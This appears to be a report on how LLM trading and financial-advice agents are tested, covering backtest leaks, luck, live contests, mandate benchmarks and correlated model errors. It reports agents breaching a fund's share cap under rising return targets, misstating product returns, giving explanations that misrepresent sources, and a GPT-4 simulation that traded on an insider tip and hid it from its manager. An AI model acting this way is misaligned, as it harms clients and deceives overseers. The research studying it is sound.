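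### Missing failures and missing costs

Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed, merged or left the stock exchange. A developer can introduce it by testing an agent on today's best-known companies. Wang's own benchmark uses 56 companies that are large now, and an equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An agent that picked shares from this list at random would have beaten the fund by about 23 percentage points on average.

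Trading costs are easier to include, but many tests leave them out. Kong and colleagues define the net return as

net return = gross return − trading costs − cost of running the model

If an agent replaces its whole portfolio every week and loses 0.1% each time to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, it loses about 5% a year, which is most of the 6% that the pension fund expects to earn. Prices can also move while the agent is working through its steps, so a test that fills orders instantly overstates the return.

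### How much can luck explain?

Even a test without leaks can mislead, because returns are so noisy. The usual measure of return for the risk taken is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / volatility

The risk-free rate is what cash or short-term government debt earns. If that is 2%, the pension fund's expected return of 6% and volatility of 8.7% give a Sharpe ratio of 0.46.

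To judge whether a record could be luck, a statistician divides the average return above the risk-free rate by its standard error, the typical size of the error in that average. Over T years the standard error is the volatility divided by √T, so the result, called the t-statistic, is

t = Sharpe ratio × √T

By convention, luck is considered an unlikely explanation for a strategy's returns once the t-statistic reaches 2. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2 only after 16 years, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. Even then, about half of such strategies would fall short through bad luck.

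No LLM agent has 16 years of uncontaminated test data. The model may have memorized outcomes from before its training data ended, and the period since then is usually only months long. By the time a long enough record existed, the developer would have replaced the model several times.

Choosing the best of many attempts makes the problem worse. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The best of 100 such strategies will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 2.5, because the largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The best of 1,000 will have a ratio of about 3.2, and either result would look outstanding to investors.

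This selection bias is a particular danger with agents because a developer can create a new strategy by rewording a prompt. Reworded prompts often lead to similar trades, so 100 of them may amount to fewer than 100 independent attempts. A buyer who sees a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 should ask how many versions the developer tried, and whether the developer then tested the final version on data not used to choose it.

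An agent's results also vary by chance from run to run. Wang found that two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run of each model would be unreliable.

### What happens when researchers remove the leaks?

Backtest results generally get worse when researchers rerun the tests. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over the six months for which earlier papers had reported success. FinMem's return on Tesla fell from the reported 61.8% to 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. The earlier studies had left out details such as exact trading costs, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from costs rather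 than other differences.

Across four shares and two models, the agents did better than holding the share in seven of 16 cases. All seven were on Tesla and Amazon, the two shares that fell, where an agent could have done better just by keeping some money in cash.

Li and colleagues then extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, including companies that had since been delisted. The agents' advantage shrank considerably. They were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell. The models' training data probably covered many of those years, which should have helped the agents, so the poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been.

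*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models. Nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote trading strategies using Chinese market data from 2022 and 2023. Each model had to commit to one strategy before the researchers ran it on 2024 data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model's strategy beat investing equally in every share.

Wang's benchmark has the most thorough protection against leaks. It releases each headline only after its publication time, runs each period with and without company names, and checks whether changing future data alters anything the agent saw earlier. Wang also measured how much of each return came from exposure to broad market movements and investment styles. The remainder, called alpha, could reflect skill in picking shares. The agents had no significant alpha in any of 91 runs. In the median run, exposure to the market and styles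 accounted for 78% of the return.

The lack of significant alpha is, on its own, weak evidence that the agents lack skill, since even a good agent would rarely reach significance in a single year. Wang's other comparisons are stronger evidence because they use many separate decisions. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average when compared with random picks from the same industry on the same day, and having no skill would give the 50th. In tests with two of the models, agents earned just as much without their news headlines. A simple trend-following rule also made more money than every agent. However, none of the six models was its developer's most capable.

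*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports better returns. Thirteen models each managed a simulated account in real time, trading ten Chinese technology-market stocks three times a day. Eight beat the return from splitting the money equally among the ten stocks.

| Test | Period | Models | Comparison | Costs included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, rerun | October 2022 to April 2023 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Holding the same share | Commission | Agents ahead in 7 of 16 cases |
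| Qian and colleagues | 2024 | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra | Equal-weight Chinese market | Fees and effect of trades on prices | None ahead |
| Wang | 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026 | Six small and mid-size models | S&P 500 fund and investment styles | Fees and effect of trades on prices | No significant alpha in 91 runs |
| Liu and colleagues | March to June 2026 | 13, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Ten shares held equally (+1.66%); SSE 50 index of large Shanghai companies (−1.87%) | Commission and tax | −3.59% to +10.84% |

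The test by Liu and colleagues covered 82 trading days, about a third of a year, which is too short to establish skill. An agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, and the highest in the test was 2.23. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best return, 10.84%, but its Sharpe ratio of 1.79 gives a t-statistic of only about 1. The best of 13 unskilled agents trading independently over the same period would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.9. The test also ran each model only once.

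*StockBench* (2025) has the same trade-off. Its agents trade on daily prices, company fundamentals and news in the months after their models' training data ended. This largely removes the memory problem, but Wang notes that it leaves a short sample from a single market.

### Live contests

Live trading rules out knowledge of the future, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, six models started with 10,000 dollars each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 MAX finished with 12,231 dollars and DeepSeek with 10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss at 63%.)

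The next season moved to US technology shares, with eight models in four contests lasting two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the capital overall and that only six of 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 achieved four of those six. It gained 12% on average, according to the organiser's statement in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*.

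Two weeks is too short to show that Grok is a skilled investor. An agent would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 10 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, and Grok's four profits aren't independent evidence because the contests shared the same market. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 later lost 20% of its 10,000 dollars trading on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) likewise found in a 50-day live test that success in one market didn't carry over to another. High scores on general tests of language models didn't predict good trading either.

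Short contests are better at exposing dangerous behaviour. An agent that loses 59% of its money in two weeks has shown that it will take ruinous risks, whatever its average return might be over 16 years.

A "live" test may still use simulated money. In *Prediction Arena*, a second group of models traded this way at live prices. Their orders always went through, while the models trading real money often could not find anyone to trade at their price. Simulated trading can therefore make an agent look better than it would with real money, even when it has no access to future data. The reported results for the second group also cover only three days of trading, which *Prediction Arena* describes as too little for statistical conclusions.

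### How many studies meet basic standards?

Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, and just two papers discussed survivorship bias.

Xia and colleagues looked more narrowly at 80 studies that tested agents' trades in a real or simulated market. They recorded which of four basic practices each study reported, and kept the 19 studies from their first search separate from the 61 they added later.

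| Practice reported | First 19 studies | Later 61 studies | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate periods for building and testing | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Treatment of companies that disappeared | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How and when orders were filled | 11 | 36 | 47 |

The increase may partly reflect better research, but Xia and colleagues warn against reading it as a trend because they searched different databases for the two groups of studies and checked their coding of the later group less thoroughly. The counts also include any study that reported a practice, however well it was done. Even on these generous figures, about four in ten studies don't report trading costs.

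### Why the tests are still useful

Most of these faults make an agent look better than it is, so a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one. If an agent does worse than a simple index fund in a test that omits costs and covers years that may be in its training data, a firm can reject it without risking any money or spending months examining it.

A backtest can also show how an agent responds to instructions, which takes far less data than showing that it makes money. Wang added a prompt rule asking for 30% cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. GPT-5.6 Luna held less in shares with the rule than without it in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Its portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 9.4 points smaller with the rule. This comparison couldn't be made as cleanly in a live contest, because each trading day happens only once.

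Kong and colleagues want researchers to meet a checklist of minimum requirements before claiming that an agent is ready for real use. They acknowledge that strict rules might slow early research, and that smaller universities may not be able to afford historical data that includes failed companies. They say researchers without this data should make a smaller claim. A team could reasonably report that its agent turns news into valid orders, for example, without saying that the orders would be profitable.

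### What a clean record of returns leaves out

An agent that passes every check and has a long, profitable record may still trade for poor reasons. Liu and colleagues compared the explanation for each trade with the news available at the time, the orders sent and the state of the account. They examined 1,070 decision points with trades and found at least one problem, or something they couldn't confirm from the records, in 73% of them. Most often, the explanation misrepresented a source or left out an important fact, such as a large loss reported in the same document that the agent cited as evidence of revenue growth.

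An agent's returns didn't show whether it had these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the most, but 68% of its trading points had a gap. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of gaps, 52%, but lost money. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 6%, even though it made errors or unverifiable statements about its own holdings, cash or profits at 49% of its trading points. A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, made no such account errors when the researchers ran it on the same period, but 41 of its 96 trades still had gaps in their evidence.

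It is less clear that the gaps lower returns. When Liu and colleagues replayed the accounts without the trades that had evidence gaps, returns rose by 8.9 percentage points on average. But removing the same number of buys and sells at random raised returns by about 5.3 points, so much of the gain came from trading less. The audit is more useful for helping a supervisor decide whether to trust an agent's explanations than for predicting profits.

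Rare losses can be missing from a record. For example, an agent that sells insurance against market crashes might gain 1% in a normal month but have a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. It would lose money on average, yet 78% of such agents would gain 12.7% in their first year without a losing month. Even five years without such a loss would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a monthly chance of it above about 5%.

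A record can also hide risks that build up across holdings. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro allocate money among 51 US shares every hour for about a week of trading. The models' written explanations justified large positions company by company, even where the shares moved closely together, and separate risk software had to reduce those positions. Two portfolios could earn the same return in a calm week even if one is much riskier. Ten equal holdings with a volatility of 20% each have a combined volatility of about 6% if they move independently, but 18% if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

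The pension fund could also mistake an agent's extra risk-taking for skill. In a year when shares return 8% and bonds 3%, moving the fund from 60% in shares to 80% would raise its return from 6% to 7%. A 30% fall in shares would then cost the fund 24 million instead of 18 million. The move would also break the fund's 60% cap on shares, which the return figure wouldn't show.

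## Do agents keep to the client's mandate, and do clients notice when they do not?

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested whether agents keep to limits like the pension fund's 60% cap on shares when they have a reason to break them. Each of the 828 cases in their benchmark, EconSafeBench, gives an agent an economic goal and a rule it must follow while pursuing that goal.

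The cases cover five jobs: managing a portfolio, quoting prices as a market maker, advising and lending to clients, setting wages, and setting prices on an online platform. An agent can fail by exceeding a numerical limit, deceiving someone, discriminating, or using private data without permission. The main limits come from real regulation. For example, the portfolio cap follows European and Chinese rules on how much of a fund may be invested in one asset.

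Ling and colleagues wrote versions of the same decision that differ in where the pressure to break a rule comes from. In one, the only pressure is a performance target. In another, the user openly asks the agent to break the rule. In the last, the user's request is legitimate, but someone else in the scenario, such as a manager or a counterparty, pushes the agent to break it.

The agent acts through tool calls, and for most rules software compares the number in the call with the limit. An agent that writes carefully about the limit but then buys too much still fails. A language model judges a few violations that can't be checked numerically, such as leaving out a disclosure. It agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 92 decisions.

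All eight models broke some rules. The overall violation rate ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. GPT-5.4's rate was 10.7%, and most of the others were near 25%.

These totals are weak evidence about investment, because the highest rates came from wages and platform prices. In portfolio management, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke a rule in 0.3% of their actions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 29.2%. The 0.3% rate poorly predicted how the same two models behaved under more pressure.

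### The cap that nobody asked them to break

In the position-limit cases, one of the fund's holdings has done well, and buying more of it would take the fund over its cap on a single risky asset. The table shows how often each model's trades broke the cap.

| Model | Return target only | User asks for a breach | Someone else presses for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
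| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 0% | 81% |

None of the eight models broke the cap when the user explicitly asked them to, but two broke it more than 90% of the time when given only a return target. A firm that tested the agents only with explicit requests would have missed these breaches.

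Ling and colleagues compare this to companies where a performance metric leaves out a rule, and people pursuing the metric gradually stop following the rule without anyone telling them to. A simpler explanation may also apply. A request to break the cap draws attention to the cap, and developers train models to refuse improper requests, whereas a return target contains no improper request to refuse. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

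The pattern doesn't hold for every rule. The models' violation rates ranged from 44% to 100% when the user asked for a wage below the legal minimum, but from 0% to 25% when the user gave only a cost target. A firm therefore needs to test agents with both explicit and open requests, since either kind can produce more violations.

The percentages also rest on few cases. Ling and colleagues don't report the number of position-limit cases for each kind of pressure, but the benchmark's totals imply about 16. Each was run three times, so GPT-5.4's 2% is probably a single trade.

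Their treatment of inaction matters too. The violation rate is

violations / (violations + compliant actions)

and it leaves out every case where the agent did nothing. This is a sensible choice, since otherwise an agent that never traded would get a perfect score. But it makes the zeros harder to interpret. A model with 0% may have bought a permitted amount each time, or it may have declined most of the cases and complied in the few where it traded.

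Ling and colleagues give rates of inaction only for GLM-5, and only for groups of cases where the rate exceeded 20%, which don't include the position-limit cases. In other groups, the violation rate can depend heavily on how inaction is counted. In one group of market-making cases about disclosing risks, GLM-5 took no action 92% of the time. Its violation rate there is 33% under the benchmark's rule, 6% if inaction counts as compliance, and 94% if it counts as a violation.

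### When the target moves out of reach

A second test ran each agent for 30 periods with a memory of its past actions. The return target rose after period 10 and again after period 20. In a matched control, each agent did the same job with the target fixed at its starting level.

| Model | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 100% | 96.7% |
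| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 90% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 87.5% | 84% |

Every model complied for the first ten periods. Once the target exceeded what any permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate immediately rose to 87.5%. The controls had no violations, so the higher target caused the breaches, not the task's length or difficulty.

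The pension fund could easily create the same conflict. If shares return 8% and bonds 3%, the fund can expect at most 6% under its 60% cap on shares. If the board sets a target of 6.5%, the agent would need to hold 70% in shares to reach it. The agent must then either miss the target or break the cap, however skilfully it divides the money between the two assets.

The test forces agents to give up one of two conflicting instructions, so the 87.5% figure reflects which one they give up, not how often they break mandates in ordinary work. The sudden rise in breaches is also partly due to the test raising the target in steps. But many real targets rise this way too, every quarter or year, and a supervisor who waits for breaches to increase gradually would see nothing until the agent was breaking the limit on nearly every trade.

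An agent could have kept to the limit by trading only up to the cap and missing its target. In a parallel test with wages, the final cost target was below the legal minimum wage, and GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash never went below the minimum. Nobody has explained why GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 kept to the wage law but broke a fund's cap almost every time under the same kind of pressure.

Each model had only three runs, so each percentage comes from at most 30 decisions, and decisions within a run are far from independent. None of the eight models was among the strongest available by late 2026. Stronger models may do better, but there is some reason to doubt it. In portfolio management, GPT-5.4 was far safer than GPT-5.4-mini on single decisions but no safer over 30 periods.

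The easiest precaution is for the firm to calculate the best return the mandate permits before it sets a target. A target above that return contradicts the mandate, and the firm should fix the instructions before an agent or a human manager has to choose between them. Hard limits in software outside the agent can then block any order that breaks the cap, whatever the reason for it.

Researchers knew about the tension between targets and rules before these models existed. In a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed a portfolio under pressure to perform and traded on an insider tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then usually hid the tip when reporting to its manager.

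### Leanings that the client didn't choose

An agent can stay within every limit and still tilt a portfolio in a direction the client never asked for. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models for such leanings, including GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-V3. They used a separate model to invent arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large US companies. Each model saw as many arguments for buying as for selling, and every argument predicted a move of exactly 5%, so a consistent choice had to come from the model.

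Each model decided ten times per company, and its preference score was

|buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10

Llama4-Scout's average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 depending on the industry, so it usually made the same choice nine or ten times out of ten. GPT-4.1's ranged from 0.34 to 0.48. A model that chose at random would score about 0.25, because ten coin tosses rarely split evenly, so GPT-4.1's leaning was weaker than it looks.

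The score doesn't distinguish buying from selling, so a model that always sold a company's shares would score the same as one that always bought them. It therefore can't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest companies and 0.67 for the smallest, which shows only that its verdicts on the largest were more consistent.

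The comparison of investment styles is more informative. One argument relied on momentum, the idea that recent winners keep winning, and the opposing one on a contrarian view, that recent losers recover. Four of the six models sided with the contrarian view significantly more often. A client who wanted a momentum strategy could have received something closer to a contrarian one.

The models also often kept to their leanings when given stronger evidence against them. Most changed their decision less than 60% of the time when given arguments for a 15% move against their usual choice and only a 5% move in its favour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that newer reasoning models may simply compare the two numbers, so the test may not work on them.

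*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports a cruder bias in seven models from the same period or earlier, which consistently favoured particular products such as Apple shares. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' recommendations also moved towards whatever rating an analyst's report contained, in tests that included fake opinions. Mandates rarely mention these biases, so comparing a portfolio with its mandate won't reveal them. A firm can test for them by swapping company names or reversing the analyst's rating, and checking whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't.

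### Does the advice fit the client?

For a retail client, the closest equivalent to a mandate is the legal requirement that advice suit the client's circumstances and willingness to take risk. EconSafeBench includes a few cases that test this. In one group, an adviser is behind on its sales target, and riskier products count double towards it. When that target was the only pressure, seven of the eight models never recommended a product above the client's risk tolerance.

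The models were less careful with facts. In another group, a client mentions that a competitor has quoted a higher return. When they again had only a target to meet, the models misstated their own product's past return in 31% to 71% of cases. GLM-5, the safest model overall, did so in 62%.

A suitable recommendation should depend on more than one fact about the client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether LLM recommendations do, using 1,000 invented clients and four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each model built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed.

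For most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the number of years until the client needed the money were far less predictive, and income hardly mattered. The weights were more even for GPT-5.4. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but for the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

There is no agreed weight for risk tolerance, and a heavy one may be reasonable, but it becomes a problem if the client's answer is unreliable. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a US survey that asked thousands of households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers from "no risk" to "substantial risk". Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% gave a different answer in 2009.

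The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models from late 2026, once with each answer, keeping every other fact the same. Changing the answer moved the recommended share of savings in stocks by an average of 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 35 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other five models in between. Sending the same description twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. For a saver with $100,000, a 30-point increase puts another $30,000 into stocks, and a 30% fall in the market would then cost $9,000 more.

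Part of the change between 2007 and 2009 was surely real, since the financial crisis happened between the two surveys. But a separate group rated themselves twice, six months apart with no crisis in between, and their ratings changed by about as much.

Statisticians have a standard way to handle an unreliable answer, which is to pull it towards what the person's other circumstances would predict:

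estimate = m + λ × (x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer, m is the answer predicted from the client's other circumstances, ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that those circumstances explain. In the survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If the predicted answer is level 2 and the client ticks level 3, the best estimate is about 2.33. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that this correction would cut the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. Their calculation assumes that a model's response to an answer it is told is very reliable shows how attitude should affect advice by the model's own standard.

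Telling the models that the answer is unreliable worked less well. It made some of them more consistent, but they then relied more on the client's age. Clients who had refused to take any risk got a recommendation of 22% in stocks instead of 4%, which overrides their clear instruction.

Asking the client a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the first answer, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change. Real clients may be less consistent than scripted ones. Human advisers who rely on a single answer would have the same problem, but it is easier to test a model for it by running the same client twice with one answer changed.

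### Can clients tell good advice from bad?

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people spot unsuitable advice and ignore it. They recruited 64 people at a university, 60 of whom gave usable data. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. An adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even then, interviewed the participants about their preferences and discussed four shares with them. The participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each ranking and an expert's, where 1 would mean the same order.

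In the first experiment, 29 people used both an adviser that was given the interview's findings and one that wasn't. The correlation between their ranking of the shares and the expert's was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the other. Personalisation helped only when the adviser had captured more than half of the investor's preferences. The correlation was then 0.48, but otherwise it was −0.23, which means participants tended to reverse the expert's order.

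Their ratings barely reflected any of this. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.69 for the personalised adviser and 5.35 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of seven questions, only the one about how much financial knowledge the adviser provided showed a significant difference.

The second experiment is better known because Takayanagi and colleagues report that users preferred an adviser that gave worse advice. Thirty-one people compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89), which used more positive language and tended not to mention a share's drawbacks. The rankings were closer to the expert's with the conscientious adviser (0.26 against 0.12).

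That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The difference in satisfaction wasn't significant, and the gap of 0.14 between the correlations is about what chance would produce with some thirty rankings of four shares each. It is sounder to conclude that participants' opinions of an adviser were almost unrelated to the quality of its advice. The participants were also playing a role, with none of their own money at stake.

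Writing style affects how people judge financial advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 US adults read advice on eight financial decisions, with the same recommendation written in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. They preferred the expert style, even without a label naming the source. An agent can write in any style, so a professional tone is poor evidence that its judgement is sound.

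### Following the chatbot to the worse fund

People don't always act on advice they say they trust, so the strongest evidence comes from choices that affect their pay. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment on such choices, run with 3,700 participants in April and May 2026. Each investor first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

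Which provider is better depends on the amount invested, not on the market's return, which multiplies what the investor keeps by the same factor with either provider. Before any return, an investor who puts in 50 units keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 with A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with B, so A is better. For 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, identified the better provider 99% of the time when asked neutrally.

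In the experiment, however, the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote one of the providers, chosen at random. Without any advice, 64% of investors picked the better provider. The table shows the share who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
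| Another participant, paid on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

A chatbot that promoted the worse provider cut the share of good choices almost in half. The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers, whether it promoted the better or the worse provider. Participants who worked as financial advisers were somewhat more persuasive than the lay advisers, but less persuasive than the chatbot.

The second row shows the effect of a warning. These investors knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice, but the disclosure made no significant difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the disclosure raised good choices by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a modest benefit is still possible. The warning also didn't say which provider would earn the bank its bonus. A more specific warning, such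 as "We earn more if you choose B", might work better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from outside finance, where disclosing sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the influence of chatbots that promoted sponsored products.

The chatbot followed an instruction to mislead, whereas most errors in an agent's analysis are accidental. But investors could see only the argument, not the instruction, and an agent that picks the wrong formula by mistake can argue just as fluently.

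There is even less evidence that general disclaimers work. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The title's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence is based mainly on written comments from a few participants.

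None of these experiments showed clients a probability or a range, so they did not test whether an honest statement of uncertainty would make people more careful. A memo that gives the pension fund's likely return as −9% to 21% might prompt the committee to ask what the range is based on. The range might also reassure them, as a disclaimer reassured one of Todkar's participants, who trusted the AI more because it seemed aware of its limits.

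## Does agreement among several models make a recommendation safer?

Clients often can't tell good advice from bad, so many developers have other models check a recommendation before anyone reads it. In one common design, agents with roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager debate a recommendation or vote on it. Agents exchange messages in 10 of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed. A simpler practice is to ask a second model whether the first model's memo looks right.

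Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three agents each decide whether the pension fund should keep its 60/40 split, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5% of the time. If the three are always right or wrong together, a majority vote is no more accurate than one agent and a unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time, but the committee can't tell from a unanimous answer alone which case applies.

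A checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its memos and the checker misses one error in five, 2% of memos pass the check with a serious error. If the checker misreads the same passages as the agent, it will miss far more. The LLM judge in the FinVerify study accepted most of the agents' wrong answers, but the study didn't measure how many of these it accepted because it shared the agents' misunderstanding.

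### The error that averaging can't remove

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much several models can improve on one. Suppose N models each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term comes from mistakes specific to each model, which increasingly cancel out as more models are averaged. The second comes from mistakes the models share. It doesn't depend on N, so it sets a floor that adding models can't lower.

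Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Even an unlimited number of models would only about halve the variance, and two models with independent errors would do the same. In general, N models are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.48, three models are worth about 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.9.

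These figures come from an experiment in which seven models traded in 64 invented scenarios. The scenarios varied the recent trend, the volatility, the views of analysts and the gap between a share's price and its true value. For each model, the researchers fitted a line that predicted its trades from the price gap. They then measured how strongly the parts of the trades that the lines didn't explain were correlated across models.

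Some of that unexplained part may be sensible behaviour, such as trading less when prices are volatile, rather than error. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of each model's random variation and tends to raise the correlation. On the other hand, the formula doesn't count mistakes that every model makes every time. If all the models leave out the pension fund's obligations, averaging their answers doesn't correct the error, and the variance doesn't include it.

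The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by two general tests unrelated to finance. Ross and colleagues report that this relationship is highly significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the 21 pairs of models aren't independent observations. Each of the seven models belongs to six pairs, so a single erratic model would lower six correlations. The models they list range from a Llama with 3 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of the pattern may come from weak models that trade erratically.

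A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), supports the finding about capability. It covered more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. It also found more shared errors between models from the same developer. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider, but the larger study is the better guide on that point.

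### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Agreement among several models does make a recommendation safer, but less often than a buyer might hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

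That comparison exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both gave the true odds on every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Still, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed this shared bias.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared copies of one model with models from different families. They used four small open-weight models and questions designed around common misconceptions. The correlation was 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between families. They attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that raters prefer. In one model family, the correlation rose from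 0.56 to 0.80 after this step.

The table shows how many independent models a group is worth at each correlation.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Three models | Ten models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, middle of the cited range | 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Seven models trading (Ross and colleagues) | 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
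| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Models from three companies (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

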